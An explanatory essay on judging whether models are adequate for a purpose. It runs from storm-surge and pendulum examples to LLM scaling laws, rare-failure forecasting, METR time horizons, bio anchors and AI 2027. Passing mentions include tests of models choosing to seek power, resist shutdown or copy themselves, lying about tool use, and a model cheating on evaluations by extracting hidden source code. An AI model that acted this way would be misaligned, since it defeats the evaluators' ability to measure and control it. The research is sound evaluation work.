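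One of her examples is a computer model of storm surges, the rise in sea level near a hurricane. Forecasters might need to know whether the water at certain places on the coast will exceed a dangerous level in the next 48 hours. The model is adequate for this if they nearly always get the answer right with it, using their usual data and methods. It could be adequate for this and still be useless for predicting the exact height. A very accurate model could also be inadequate if the forecasters can't supply the data it needs.

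On this view, errors are acceptable if they reliably cancel. Drude's errors cancelled in most metals, so his formula was adequate for finding the Lorenz number, though not for finding how much heat the electrons absorb.

*When is a model inadequate for a purpose?* (2022) reports that climate scientists gave less weight to certain models, or left them out, when estimating future warming but not when estimating some other quantities.

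The philosopher Joel Katzav objects that this approach sets too high a standard for climate models, since it is often unclear whether they can predict long-term changes to within a given margin. He would assess only whether their results are real possibilities. Parker replies that revealing possibilities is itself a purpose, and that a model may be adequate for it without being adequate for precise prediction.

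A general threshold such as a FAC2 of 0.5 is a poor substitute for this kind of test, because the people who set it can't know every way others will use the model. Similarly, Wallis (2026) suggests in *A challenge for adequacy-for-purpose views of data modeling* that adequacy for a purpose may not be a good way to evaluate data when the people who produce it are separate from those who use it.

### Does a close fit carry over to new cases?

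Decisions usually concern cases that nobody has tested. Scientists can't release radioactive material from a local reactor to check their dispersion model, so they might test it with other materials in other places. Parker notes that success on simple terrain may only weakly support using the model on complex terrain. Oreskes and colleagues cite a review of five groundwater studies that compared models' predictions with what later happened. None of the models had predicted accurately, sometimes because modellers had fitted them to a few unrepresentative years.

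*Applying Idealized Scientific Theories to Engineering* (Laymon 1989) treats the reliability of simplified calculations as the engineer's central problem. If a test shows that a calculation is close enough, the engineer can use it for that case, but using it for a different design requires a reason to expect a similar error.

He illustrates this with the pendulums that nineteenth-century scientists used to measure gravity. Air slows a pendulum slightly, and the obvious correction was for buoyancy, the upward push of the air on the ball. Francis Baily found that for balls an inch and a half across, the real effect was 1.8 times as large as this correction. With a brass ball about 7,000 times as dense as air, a pendulum that ticks once a second would lose about 11 ticks a day instead of 6. The buoyancy formula would still have passed a test that allowed errors of a factor of two.

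Baily's correction of 1.8 was reliable for pendulums like those he tested, but the correct figure varied with the size of the ball. Cylinders followed no simple pattern, and each needed its own correction. George Stokes later explained the extra effect by the viscosity of air, and his theory showed that the correction also depends on how widely the pendulum swings. The experiments had not revealed this, so anyone using Baily's figure for a much wider swing would have had no warning that it might not apply.

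The Tacoma Narrows Bridge in Washington State was a much more expensive case. Its designers relied on a theory that had worked for earlier suspension bridges, but their bridge was far more slender. The depth of its stiffening girders was 1/350 of the span, compared with 1/209 for the Bronx-Whitestone Bridge and 1/168 for the Golden Gate. One reviewer advised making it wider, but a team of consultants said its narrowness "should give no concern".

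The designers built the bridge to resist the sideways force of winds well over 100 miles an hour. They ignored the wind's lifting force, as engineers generally did, because it was small compared with the weight of a bridge. But the roadway was so flexible that these small forces set it twisting, and the twisting destroyed the bridge in 1940 in a wind of only about 40 miles an hour.

Engineers usually protect themselves by keeping new designs close to ones that have worked. Another protection is to find out why the simplified calculation is off, as Stokes did for the pendulum. Laymon thinks the truth of a theory matters to engineers here. To decide whether a new case is similar in the relevant ways, they need to know which description of it is more realistic, and they usually judge that by a theory they take to be true. His improvement test relies on the same kind of judgement.

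### What does passing say about the truth?

Passing a factor-of-two standard mainly supports the most modest of the three claims a match might support, that the model is useful for cases like those tested. Passing in many independent cases is also good evidence that the model has the scale right, provided a simple baseline would have failed. A high score under the two-fold rule may not meet that condition, because a baseline that predicts no interaction can also score well.

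Agreement within a factor of two is weak evidence about the mechanism. In 2012, Chang and Hanna tested the US Defense Department's dispersion model in Salt Lake City, Oklahoma City and Manhattan, comparing two ways of representing a city and several sources of wind data. The more detailed representation did only slightly better, because the readings varied so much. The tests could not show which version more accurately described how gas moves between buildings.

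Modellers often aren't trying to give a fully true account. Weisberg argues in *Validating Idealized Models* that standard theories of confirmation are therefore a poor guide to evaluating such models, because those theories explain how evidence supports the truth of a hypothesis. Failing a factor-of-two standard also doesn't show that a model is false, since turbulence alone could make a perfect model fail.

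## How are predictions of AI test scores and rare behaviours checked?

A large language model is too expensive to train many times, so developers train small ones and extrapolate. They also want to know how often a model will misbehave once millions of people use it, which a test of a few thousand questions can't show directly. Like the people who model air pollution, they need numbers for practical decisions and can soon compare many of their forecasts with measurements.

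### From small training runs to a large one

A language model learns by predicting the next piece of a text. Its loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the piece that actually came next, so a lower loss means better predictions. A scaling law is a formula for how the loss falls as developers use more data, a larger model or more compute, the amount of calculation in training. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) uses this one:

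loss = aCᵇ + c

C is the compute and b is negative. The last term, c, is the irreducible loss, which no amount of compute can lower.

Suppose three small runs, each with 100 times the compute of the one before, have losses of 3.5, 2.5 and 2.0. The first drop is 1.0 and the second is 0.5, so under this formula each drop is half the previous one. The next run should reach 1.75 and the one after that 1.625, and the loss should never fall below 1.5.

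A rough match is worthless as evidence here. The run predicted to reach 1.625 uses 10,000 times the compute of the largest small run, but a prediction of no change from 2.0 would be only 23% too high. So a useful check has to measure errors of a few per cent.

Small errors in the data also grow in the predictions. If the third run had come out at 2.05, the predictions for the next two would be 1.85 and 1.76, with a floor of 1.68. An error of 0.05 in that measurement becomes 0.10 one step ahead, 0.13 two steps ahead and 0.18 at the floor.

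Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, found the same problem in real training runs. They fitted the law several times to different samples of runs, using models with 4 million to 34 million parameters (adjustable numbers). The curves agreed well near the data, but their floors varied widely. This affected a comparison of two model designs. The curves predicted that one design would eventually overtake the other, at sizes nobody had tested, if each had its own floor, but not if they shared one.

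Small models are also hard to set up well. A developer has to choose settings such as the learning rate, which controls how much the model changes at each training step. When Lourie and colleagues tried only 4 or 16 combinations of settings at each size, they saw no scaling law. A scaling law appeared with 64 combinations and became accurate with 256.

### GPT-4's loss and coding score

OpenAI predicted GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most 1/10,000 as much compute. It made the prediction shortly after GPT-4's training began, without using any partial results. The final loss was close to the prediction, though OpenAI showed this only on a graph and gave no numerical error.

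Predicting a test score is harder than predicting the loss because a score can change abruptly while the loss changes smoothly. If a problem takes ten steps and a model gets each step right 80% of the time, it solves the whole problem 11% of the time. At 90% per step it solves the problem 35% of the time, and at 95%, 60% of the time.

OpenAI predicted GPT-4's performance on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, and registered its predictions before training finished. A model's pass rate on a problem is the share of its attempts that succeed. OpenAI fitted a power law to the average of −log(pass rate), using models with at most 1/1,000 of GPT-4's compute. It left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. OpenAI plotted the result for the third-easiest group, where the prediction was very accurate. It reported that its predictions for the other groups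 were almost as accurate, except for the easiest group, on which GPT-4 scored lower than predicted.

However, the method works only for problems that small models sometimes solve, since otherwise there is no pass rate to extrapolate. Its success therefore doesn't show that OpenAI could have predicted when a model would first solve the hardest problems. OpenAI also described a test called Hindsight Neglect, on which larger models had done worse than smaller ones until GPT-4 reversed the trend. Extrapolating from the earlier models would have wrongly predicted that GPT-4 would do worse than they did.

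### Later studies of test scores

Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, argue that test scores are more predictable than many researchers think. Their formula for accuracy has no floor:

−log(accuracy) = A / C^α

If each tenfold increase in compute halves the negative logarithm of a model's score, a score of 25% will rise to 50%, then 71%, 84% and 92%. Scores on multiple-choice tests were first rescaled so that random guessing counted as zero.

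Researchers fitted a formula to smaller training runs and used it to predict the scores of larger ones, with up to 6.7 times the compute, on 12 tests. The average error was 2.0 percentage points, ranging from half a point on a science quiz to 5.6 points on mathematics word problems. On one coding test the error was only 1.5 points, but that was 13% of the score because the models did badly on it.

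Krajewski and colleagues also tried the more common two-stage method, which predicts a loss from compute and then a score from the loss. Two versions of it missed by an average of 4.4 and 4.7 points, compared with 1.5 for the direct formula. They attribute this to first-stage errors making the second stage worse. A direct formula with more adjustable numbers fitted the small runs more closely than the simple one, but had a larger average error on the large runs, 2.0 points.

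*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tests from an earlier study. Only 18 (39%) showed scores that improved smoothly and predictably as the loss fell. On the other 28, scores got worse with scale, went up and down, jumped suddenly, were very noisy or showed no trend. The count of 28 covers irregular trends rather than failed forecasts for larger models.

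Scores on the same test can also follow different patterns in different studies. On CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions, scores rose and fell in one study but followed a clean trend in another that offered a different number of answer choices. The model designs also differed, so the number of choices may not fully explain the difference.

If only 39% of all tests were predictable, 12 tests picked at random would all be predictable about once in 80,000 tries. The two studies must therefore differ in their tests, their conditions or what they count as predictable. Krajewski and colleagues used well-known tests and one training recipe, and they dropped runs that scored within five points of random guessing from the main fit. Their result is good evidence that scores are predictable under those conditions, but weak evidence about a new test or a model trained on different data.

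A developer choosing between two sets of training data may need to know only which will produce the better large model. In addition to the percentage error in predicted scores, *Signal and Noise* (2025) therefore measures "decision accuracy", which is how often small models rank the datasets in the same order as large ones do.

### Forecasting behaviour that testers have not seen

A test of 1,000 queries has a 0.1% chance of catching a failure that happens once in a million queries. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that because people use these models so much, failures nobody saw in development are likely to become prominent after release.

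In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to forecast rare failures from small tests. They begin with a query's elicitation probability, the chance that a single answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour. If a model refuses a dangerous request 999 times out of 1,000, the elicitation probability is 0.1%. Testers learn little about this number from one refusal, but they can estimate it by sampling many answers. They can also calculate the probability of a particular answer directly from the model.

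Much of the risk comes from the few queries with the highest elicitation probabilities. Jones and colleagues take the ten highest probabilities in the test and fit a straight line relating −log(−log p) to the logarithm of how rare such a query is. The line implies that −log p shrinks by the same factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. Suppose the highest probability is typically 10⁻⁸ among 100 queries and 10⁻⁴ among 1,000. The exponent halves with each tenfold increase, so the forecast is 10⁻² for 10,000 queries and 10⁻¹ for 100,000. Krajewski and colleagues use the same formula for test scores, with compute in place of queries.

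In the first experiments, on misuse, a language model wrote 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics, and Jones and colleagues mostly measured the probability of one particular harmful answer to each query. In the second set, on misaligned choices, they gave a model 100,000 different sets of standing instructions and asked it two-choice questions in which one option was to seek power, resist being shut down or copy itself elsewhere.

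Most forecasts were made from 100 to 1,000 queries and checked on 10,000 to 90,000. The baseline fitted a bell curve to the scores of all the test queries, not just the highest ten. The table gives the average size of the log error, ignoring whether the forecast was too high or too low.

| Forecast | Highest-ten method | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse: highest elicitation probability | 1.7 | 2.4 |
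| Misuse: share of queries above a set probability | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Misuse: chance of at least one harmful answer | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Misaligned choices: highest elicitation probability | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Misaligned choices: share of queries above a set probability | 1.0 | 4.1 |

When 900 queries were used to forecast the misuse risk for 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten. For the highest elicitation probability, the share across the misuse tests was 72%. That figure doesn't show how far off the other 28% were. If it covers the same forecasts as the average log error of 1.7, the successes contributed at most 0.72 to that average, so the failures must have missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average, or a factor of about 3,000.

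The method clearly beat the baseline, but the baseline was weak because the middle of a distribution may be a poor guide to its extremes. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled answers repeatedly and looked for any useful harmful information. There they compared their method with a simpler baseline, which used the highest elicitation probability seen in the test as its forecast. The baseline had an average log error of 0.47, compared with 0.17 for their method.

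These experiments drew the test queries and the later queries from the same source, but real attackers change their approach when one fails. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) criticises using one handwritten answer as a stand-in for harm, because a model can give the same dangerous information in many other words. Some researchers try to estimate the probability of a specific rare output more precisely, sometimes from the network's internal activity. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) treats this as complementary to forecasting how risk grows with use.

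### Checking forecasts against real use

OpenAI has compared forecasts with what its models did after release. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, its researchers replay past conversations with a new model and count its unwanted responses. OpenAI tracked 20 categories of these responses, including lying about tool use. According to *OpenAI’s Deployment Simulation Extends Pre-Deployment Risk Assessment to Agentic Coding* (2026), a blog's summary of the work, OpenAI registered its predictions for GPT-5.4 in advance, and the median error was a factor of 1.5.

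That is a much smaller error than a factor of ten, but a forecaster might do almost as well by assuming that the new model will behave like the old one. OpenAI compared its simulation with this baseline in 11 categories whose rates had changed by at least a factor of 1.5, and the simulation was closer in 8. Coin tosses would produce a result at least that good 11% of the time. The choice of categories also favoured the simulation, because a baseline that predicts no change must be wrong by at least a factor of 1.5 in all of them. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* reports that the simulation got the direction of change right 92% of the time, while the baseline can't predict a direction.

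In another study, OpenAI used a public collection of chats instead of its own. About 95% of the predicted rates were within a factor of 11 of the real ones, which spanned four orders of magnitude. If the real rates had been spread evenly over that range, a fixed guess in the middle would have been that close about half the time. The public chats were therefore informative, but the correlation between predicted and real rates was 0.65, which leaves more than half of the variation between rates unexplained.

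*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) notes that simulating deployment becomes less informative as events get rarer. OpenAI analysed about 1.3 million conversations. A failure that occurs in one in ten million conversations would appear 0.13 times on average in a sample of that size, so it would most likely not appear at all. Below some rate, developers have to extrapolate, as Jones and colleagues did.

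### When does a factor of ten change the decision?

Suppose a developer expects a million queries. If each has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a serious failure, the expected number of failures is 1, and the chance of at least one is 63%. If the true probability is one in ten million, the expected number is 0.1 and the chance is about 10%.

Whether this matters depends on the cost of a failure and the cost of preventing it. Suppose each failure does $1 million of damage, and a safeguard that prevents them all costs $200,000. The expected damage is $1 million at the higher rate and $100,000 at the lower one, so the safeguard is worth buying only at the higher rate. The break-even point is one failure in 5 million queries, and a forecast that could be wrong by a factor of ten can't show whether the model's failure rate is above or below that.

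The safeguard is too expensive at either rate if a failure is only a rude reply that costs $100, and worth buying at either rate if a failure costs $1 billion. The number of queries also matters. Over a billion queries, the two rates imply 1,000 and 100 failures, so a developer who can't accept even one has to act at either rate.

Ordinary testing is slow to distinguish the two rates. A million queries would produce no failures 37% of the time at the higher rate and 90% of the time at the lower, so that result would favour the lower rate by a Bayes factor of only 2.5. Ruling out the higher rate with 95% confidence takes about 3 million queries without a failure.

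### What a good check contains

| | GPT-4's coding score | Krajewski and colleagues | Jones and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest step beyond the data | At least 1,000 times the compute | 6.7 times the compute | 900 times the queries in most tests |
| Forecast fixed in advance | Yes | No, but they held out the larger runs | No, but they held out the later queries |
| Main comparison | None | Other formulas | A bell curve |
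| Calibrated intervals | No | No | No |
| Over- and underestimates reported separately | For one group of problems | No | Yes |

A check should include runs or samples larger than any used for the fit, and it supports only forecasts that extrapolate about as far as the ones it tested. In the table, the longest tests by Jones and colleagues covered less than a thousandfold increase in queries. They think their method could extend to billions of queries with only slightly more extrapolation, but going from 1,000 queries to a billion is a millionfold increase. Longer-range forecasts, such as extrapolations of how long a task AI systems can complete, are harder to check because the result may not be known for years.

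Holding out data is a weaker check than fixing a forecast before the large runs, because a researcher who already has those runs can try several formulas and report the best one.

Predictions are often best compared with a simple baseline. *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026) tested methods of predicting how a training run will continue. On three collections of runs, fitting a power law gave an average error 29% to 48% lower than assuming the latest value would stay the same. Reusing the average shape of past runs did better than the power law on all three. But for fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model, the average shape did worse than assuming no change. For reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, the power law was not clearly better than assuming no change.

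Forecasters should also give intervals and check that they are calibrated, meaning that 90% intervals contain the true value about 90% of the time. If only 12 out of 20 independent intervals do, the intervals are almost certainly too narrow, since calibrated ones would do that badly in about one set of 20 in every 2,400. Based on the 72% figure from Jones and colleagues, a range of a factor of ten either way would be roughly a 72% interval. Intervals must also be narrow enough to use. One that runs from one in a thousand to one in a billion may nearly always contain the true value, but it would not help the developer who is considering the safeguard.

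Underestimates and overestimates need separate figures because an underestimate can lead a developer to release a dangerous model, while an overestimate may lead to an unnecessary safeguard. In the misuse tests, the method that used the ten highest values underestimated the highest elicitation probability 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the baseline. The lower rate is reassuring, but the size of the underestimates matters as much as how often they occur.

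### Does a good prediction explain the curve?

A fitted curve makes approximate predictions. When it correctly predicts the result of a larger run, this is evidence that the same pattern continues at that size, but usually little evidence for any particular explanation of the pattern. Krajewski and colleagues say they have no mechanism to offer. Across their 12 tests, the simple formula missed by an average of 2.0 points and the more flexible one by 2.5, so the scores would hardly distinguish a theory that led to one formula from a theory that led to the other.

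Jones and colleagues have a mathematical reason for their straight line. For a wide range of distributions, the largest value in a big sample follows one of three patterns, and one of these, the Gumbel distribution, produces the line they fitted. Because so many distributions lead to the Gumbel pattern, a successful forecast can't show why certain queries make a model misbehave. Even the extremes of the baseline's bell curve approach the Gumbel pattern. The better forecasts came from fitting the highest values instead of the whole set, and they aren't evidence for the Gumbel pattern over the bell curve's own extremes.

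Better evidence for an explanation comes from measuring its parts separately, as Gay-Lussac and Welter did for the speed of sound. *Small-Scale Experiments*, by Lourie and colleagues, explains missing scaling laws by saying that good settings are harder to find for small models, and it measures this directly. Among randomly chosen settings, 7.9% came close to the best loss in models with 4 million parameters, compared with 28.1% in models with 134 million. Somebody who tries four random settings at each size would therefore find a good one 28% of the time for the smaller models and 73% of the time for the larger ones. The small models would often look worse than they should, which would distort the curve. This supports the paper's explanation for missing scaling laws, but it does not explain why a well-tuned model's loss follows a power law.

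## What does a roughly correct long-range AI forecast show?

A 2020 forecast that AI would match human workers in the 2050s could take 30 years to test. Until then, people can only check its intermediate predictions or compare it with newer forecasts.

Many recent forecasts rely on the time horizon, a measure from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. Kwa and colleagues (2025) timed skilled people on software and research tasks, then gave the same tasks to AI systems. A system's 50% time horizon is how long skilled people take to do tasks that the system has a 50% chance of completing. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the best models in early 2025, this was about 50 minutes. The horizon of the leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

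### Errors in level and errors in growth

A forecast of exponential growth can get the level or the growth rate wrong. If the true horizon is always ten times shorter than the forecast, every milestone arrives about 3.3 doubling times late, because that is how long the horizon takes to grow tenfold. This delay is the same whether the milestone is two years away or ten. If the growth rate is wrong, the error gets larger the further ahead the forecast extends.

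METR's estimates of the doubling time differ by more than a factor of two, depending on the tasks and the period. With the larger set of tasks in METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), the time horizon doubled every 89 days from 2024 onwards. The old tasks gave 109 days for the same period, and the full series since 2019 gives 196.5 days.

| Doubling time | Delay from a tenfold error in level | Growth over two years |
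|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 296 days | About 300-fold |
| 109 days | 362 days | About 100-fold |
| 196.5 days | 653 days | 13-fold |

The fastest and slowest trends differ by a factor of 22 after two years, but they take 540 days to differ by a factor of ten. Someone who chose the wrong trend could therefore pass a factor-of-ten test for almost 18 months.

A measurement can also be too imprecise to distinguish the rates. In November 2025, METR estimated the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max at 162 minutes, with a range of 75 to 350 minutes, and called this on trend. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released about nine months earlier, had a horizon of 50 minutes. From that starting point, a seven-month doubling time predicts 120 minutes and a 109-day doubling time predicts 275, both within the range. Even a forecast of no change would have been only 3.2 times too low.

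### Can the measurement test the forecast?

In June 2026 METR tried to measure the horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model. The model often cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol (2026) gives three results, depending on how the cheating is counted.

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
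| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | None given |

A forecast of 50 hours would be 4.4 times too high by the first method, 1.4 times too low by the second and at least 5.4 times too low by the third. The first and third results differ by at least 4.6 doublings, which is more than 13 months of progress at the fast rate and almost two and a half years at the slow one.

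METR did not consider any of these numbers robust. It concluded that the model was not far ahead of its rivals, based partly on other test scores and partly on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. That conclusion may well be right, but because it relies partly on the trend, it can't also be used to test the trend.

The other sources of error are smaller. In March 2026, METR (2026) reported that fixing a mistake in its statistical model had cut recent horizons by up to 20%. At the 89-day rate, a 20% error shifts a date by about a month. Because the fix changed older horizons less, it also lowered the estimated growth rate slightly.

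Equal multiples of the time horizon may not represent equal amounts of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a task takes people. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly more difficult for the systems, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Both steps are tenfold increases, so a forecast that missed by either one would have the same log error.

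One of the original study's main authors wrote for METR (2026) that many readers overstate the precision of time horizons. He also warned that a horizon is not the length of time an AI system can work independently. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* treats measurements above 16 hours as unreliable with its current tasks. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues wrote in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are increasingly hard to measure.

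### Biological anchors

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra published an influential forecast of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly meaning AI as capable as people. Her report estimated how much computation it would take to train such a system, then how quickly developers would be able to afford it:

years to wait = factors of ten still needed / factors of ten gained per year

She estimated the amount needed by taking a weighted average of several "biological anchors". One was based on the computing power of a human brain. The largest, 10⁴⁵ operations, was an estimate of all the computation in animal brains throughout evolution. She estimated the rate of gain by multiplying growth in spending, falls in the price of computing and improvements in algorithms. The product is the growth in effective compute, a measure in which a twofold improvement in algorithms counts the same as twice as many chips.

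Her median date was in the early 2050s. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors*, a 2026 retrospective, compares her inputs with later estimates from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends. She was close on spending and chip prices, so she more or less predicted the boom in data centres. But she expected algorithms to become 30% more efficient each year, and the later estimate is 200%.

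A simplified version of the model shows how much this mattered. GPT-3, the most advanced model of 2020, took about 10²³ operations to train, and the retrospective puts the remaining gap at about 12 factors of ten. Crossing it by 2053 requires effective compute to grow about 2.3-fold a year. (The retrospective says that forecasters expected 3.6-fold, but at that rate the date would be about 2042.)

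| Assumption | Growth per year | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Growth implied by the 2053 date | 2.3-fold | 2053 |
| Algorithms improve as fast as in the main study Cotra used | 3.0-fold | 2045 |
| Algorithms improve 200% a year | 5.3-fold | 2036 |
| All inputs from Epoch AI | 10.7-fold | 2031 |

The second row is a simple extrapolation. Cotra's main source found that the computation needed to match a 2012 image-recognition system had halved every 16 months, an improvement of 68% a year. She assumed slower progress because researchers can improve a narrow test more easily than a broad ability. Her argument was reasonable, but it made the forecast worse. Later research found that measured progress can vary tenfold between easy and hard tasks, and image recognition was an easy one. Cotra had warned that she had spent less time on algorithms than on any other part of the model.

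Some errors did cancel, because the highest and lowest anchors pulled the average in opposite directions. Using only a brain-sized system that plans over hours or days gives almost the same date. The retrospective can't show whether this was good design or luck. Either way, a tenfold error in the computation needed would move the date by less than three years at the growth rate Cotra expected, and by less than one year at Epoch AI's rate. Cotra's errors in the growth rate all moved the forecast date for AGI later, whereas Drude's two large errors offset each other.

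David Schneider-Joseph found another weakness, which Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 422* repeats. Cotra estimated that the algorithms of 2020 were about 300 times less efficient than the brain, give or take a factor of ten. She based this partly on comparisons of dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. Those comparisons would have given a similar figure 20 years earlier or later, although algorithms improve nearly 200-fold in 20 years even at 30% a year. If her estimate was right for 2020, it was not because of these comparisons.

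The corrected model's date of about 2030 agrees with many current forecasts, but those forecasts are not measurements. The correction is still better than an adjustment chosen to give a popular date, because Epoch AI measured spending and efficiency separately. It supports the claim that more effective compute produces better AI, but it doesn't show whether 12 factors of ten are enough for AGI.

Critics had identified some of these problems early. The blogger nostalgebraist pointed out that an elaborate model could depend mainly on one or two parameters, and gave the algorithm estimate as an example. The researcher Marius Hobbhahn thought the model was overconfident because it used single values instead of ranges for important inputs. The model assigned less than a 10% chance to dates as early as today's median forecast.

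### AI 2027

*AI 2027*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, describes AI systems automating coding, then AI research, and becoming superintelligent by the end of 2027. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland, a co-author, says the timing was close to lead author Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast when they began writing. He accepts that so much detail makes any one scenario less likely.

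In early 2026, the AI Futures Project graded its own scenario in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. Overall, the measured quantities had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead, at an annual rate of about $20 billion against a predicted $18 billion, but its valuation reached $500 billion about four months late.

The result for SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, shows that a close match can mean little. The scenario predicted that the best score would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, and it reached 74.5%. The prediction was only 14% too high, but the score had risen only a fifth as much as predicted. A forecast of no change would have been just 3% too low.

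The 65% figure depends on how the project combined its measures. Averaging categories of prediction gives 58% to 66%, while averaging individual predictions gives 75%, with a median of 84%. The project preferred to average categories because 7 of its 15 predictions were about compute.

By August 2026, AI Futures Project put progress at 70% to 90% of the predicted pace. Some of the change was real, since the valuation measure had gone from 44% of the predicted pace to about on trend within months, according to a comment from the scenario's side on Second Thoughts. But the project had also dropped some earlier predictions from the calculation, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores, so the two grades cover different sets of predictions.

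Measuring progress as a single pace also assumes that events will follow the predicted route, only sooner or later. If progress continued at 65% of the predicted speed, the transition from automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029 instead of happening within 2027. Readers could still calculate a pace for a scenario with the wrong route, because revenue and compute would probably rise on many routes. Qualitative predictions test the route better. The scenario's section on early 2026, about automated coding, did well, but the government-led consolidation of Chinese AI projects predicted for mid-2026 had not happened.

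### The dispute over accelerating growth

The blogger titotal criticised the scenario's timelines model in 2025. In one version of the model, each doubling of the time horizon takes 10% less time than the last. If the first takes d months, the time for N doublings is:

10d × (1 − 0.9^N)

However large N is, the total can't exceed 10d, so the horizon becomes infinite on a fixed date. If the first doubling takes six months, that date is five years away. Titotal objected that the starting horizon then hardly affects the forecast. Suppose a milestone is ten doublings away:

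| Starting horizon | Extra wait, steady doubling | Extra wait, accelerating growth |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times shorter | 20 months | 6 months |
| A million times shorter | 10 years | 18 months |

With this curve, the forecast date depends mostly on the assumption of acceleration. An accurate measurement of today's horizon provides little support for the date, because a very inaccurate one would have led to a similar date.

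The forecasters accepted some corrections but still expected growth to accelerate. One argument is that an AI system that could do everything people can would have no limit on the length of its tasks, so the horizon must become infinite at some finite level of ability. That doesn't show that the acceleration has already begun, or that 10% is the right figure.

The project also acknowledged that a curve it had shared contained an error. METR's 80% horizon, the length of task that a system completes 80% of the time, had moved at 1.04 times the pace of a central curve from the model, but only 0.66 times the pace of the mistaken one. For the end of 2026, the project's original model predicts an 80% horizon of about three working weeks and its newer model predicts about a year, though both were set to follow the scenario's overall speed. These predictions differ by a factor of about 17, so a measurement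 within a factor of ten of one could easily be within a factor of ten of the other.

In August the project conceded that people strongly disagree about the acceleration, and that this can lead to vastly different predictions. Its preferred method now uses coding uplift, which is how many times faster programmers work with AI. Kokotajlo estimated that the uplift was 2, that the uplift minus 1 was doubling every five months, and that the uplift would be 20 when a company would rather lose its human programmers than its coding AI. For the uplift minus 1 to grow from 1 to 19 takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so a company would reach that point in spring 2028. If today's uplift were only 1.04, which he considers roughly a lower bound, the date would move to 2030.

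Three methods, based on uplift, revenue and time horizons, gave Kokotajlo nearly the same date, which struck him and made him somewhat more confident. But he had guessed the inputs to all three, so the same biases could have affected each result. Kokotajlo and his coauthors say they tried not to look at the results while choosing inputs, though Lifland saw the output of a simple uplift model before setting his own uplift inputs.

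Kokotajlo's forecasts have also changed quickly. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved his median for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028, three months after the project released a new model. Revising a forecast after new evidence is sensible, but a later match would support the revised forecast more than the original. The project now forecasts what will happen if AI advances as fast as is technically feasible. A delay caused by regulation would therefore not count against the forecast, and critics would have to work out how much of any delay was technical.

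In late 2026, commentators still disagreed about whether reality was ahead of the scenario or behind it. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* discusses a METR report which found that progress at Anthropic was about twice as fast as before October 2025 (range 1.3 to 3). Zvi considers this several months ahead of the scenario. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses data on real work inside OpenAI and Google. At OpenAI, the length of task that AI could handle with an 80% success rate grew much more slowly from June to October than the scenario predicts. Naam thinks tests favour tidy tasks that a computer can mark. Zvi and Naam could both be right, since they use different measures, but the scenario's main claim depends on faster progress continuing to increase the length of real tasks AI can handle.

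### Would a simple trend have done as well?

The accuracy of a time-horizon forecast depended on which trend the forecaster chose. In the nine months after METR's first study, horizons grew about sixfold. A seven-month doubling time would have predicted 2.4-fold growth, too low by a factor of 2.5. A 109-day doubling time gives 5.7-fold, which is nearly exact, but METR calculated it partly from those same nine months. A forecaster who extended the faster growth of 2024 would probably have done well without a theory of how AI automates research.

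Cotra, who now works at METR, faced the same choice in January 2026. The longest measured horizon was 4 hours 49 minutes, and she predicted it would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. Doubling every 196.5 days would have given 17 hours, and doubling every 89 days would have given 74 hours. Within weeks she thought her software forecasts were much too conservative (Planned Obsolescence, 2026). All three predictions are above 16 hours, the most METR can measure reliably with its current tasks, so those tasks can't show which prediction was best.

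A larger test comes from a survey by AI Digest, in which 421 people predicted where AI would be at the end of 2025. Most had some professional or academic experience with AI, and half expected machines to outdo human workers at every task by 2030. Epoch AI compared their median forecasts with the outcomes. The last two columns give the log errors of those forecasts and of a forecast of no change.

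| Quantity | Value at the start | Median forecast | Outcome | Log error, forecast | Log error, no change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | −0.01 | −0.27 |
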